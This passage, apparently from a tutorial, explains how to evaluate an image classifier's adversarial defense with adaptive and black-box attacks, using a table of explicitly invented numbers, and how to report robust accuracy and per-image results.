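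5. **Adapt the attack to the defence.** The filter changes images only slightly, so they ignore it when computing gradients but keep it when checking the answer. If the filter were random, they would also average over many draws.
6. **Repeat the basic checks.** They raise the limit in stages to 255/255, increase the number of steps tenfold and add random starts.

They run every attack on all 1,000 images and record each result separately. With invented numbers, the report might look like this:

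| Attack | Images that survive this attack | Images that survive every attack so far |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 620 | 620 |
| PGD, rescaled logits | 540 | 531 |
| Nine separate targets | 470 | 462 |
| Square Attack | 590 | 455 |
| Images made on other models | 610 | 452 |
| Adaptive attack | 410 | 398 |

Square Attack broke seven images that all the gradient attacks had missed, even though it looks weak on its own. That is 0.7 percentage points, more than enough to trigger AutoAttack's warning. This result was a good reason to suspect the filter before anyone had written the adaptive attack. The testers should now run Square Attack again on the 398 surviving images. If it still breaks several, the adaptive attack needs more work.

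The measured robust accuracy is 39.8%, with a sampling error of about 3 points either way. The designers should run the same tests on the same network with plain adversarial training and no filter. If that network correctly classifies 440 of the 1,000 images under attack, the defense probably lowers robustness instead of improving it. Since both models are tested on the same images, readers can also count the images that only one model classifies correctly under attack, which is more precise than comparing two percentages.

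The designers should publish the image-by-image results, the attacked images, and the name and version of every attack library. Anyone can then confirm that each attacked image stays within the 8/255 limit and fools the model, and later testers can focus on the 398 images where every attack has failed so far.
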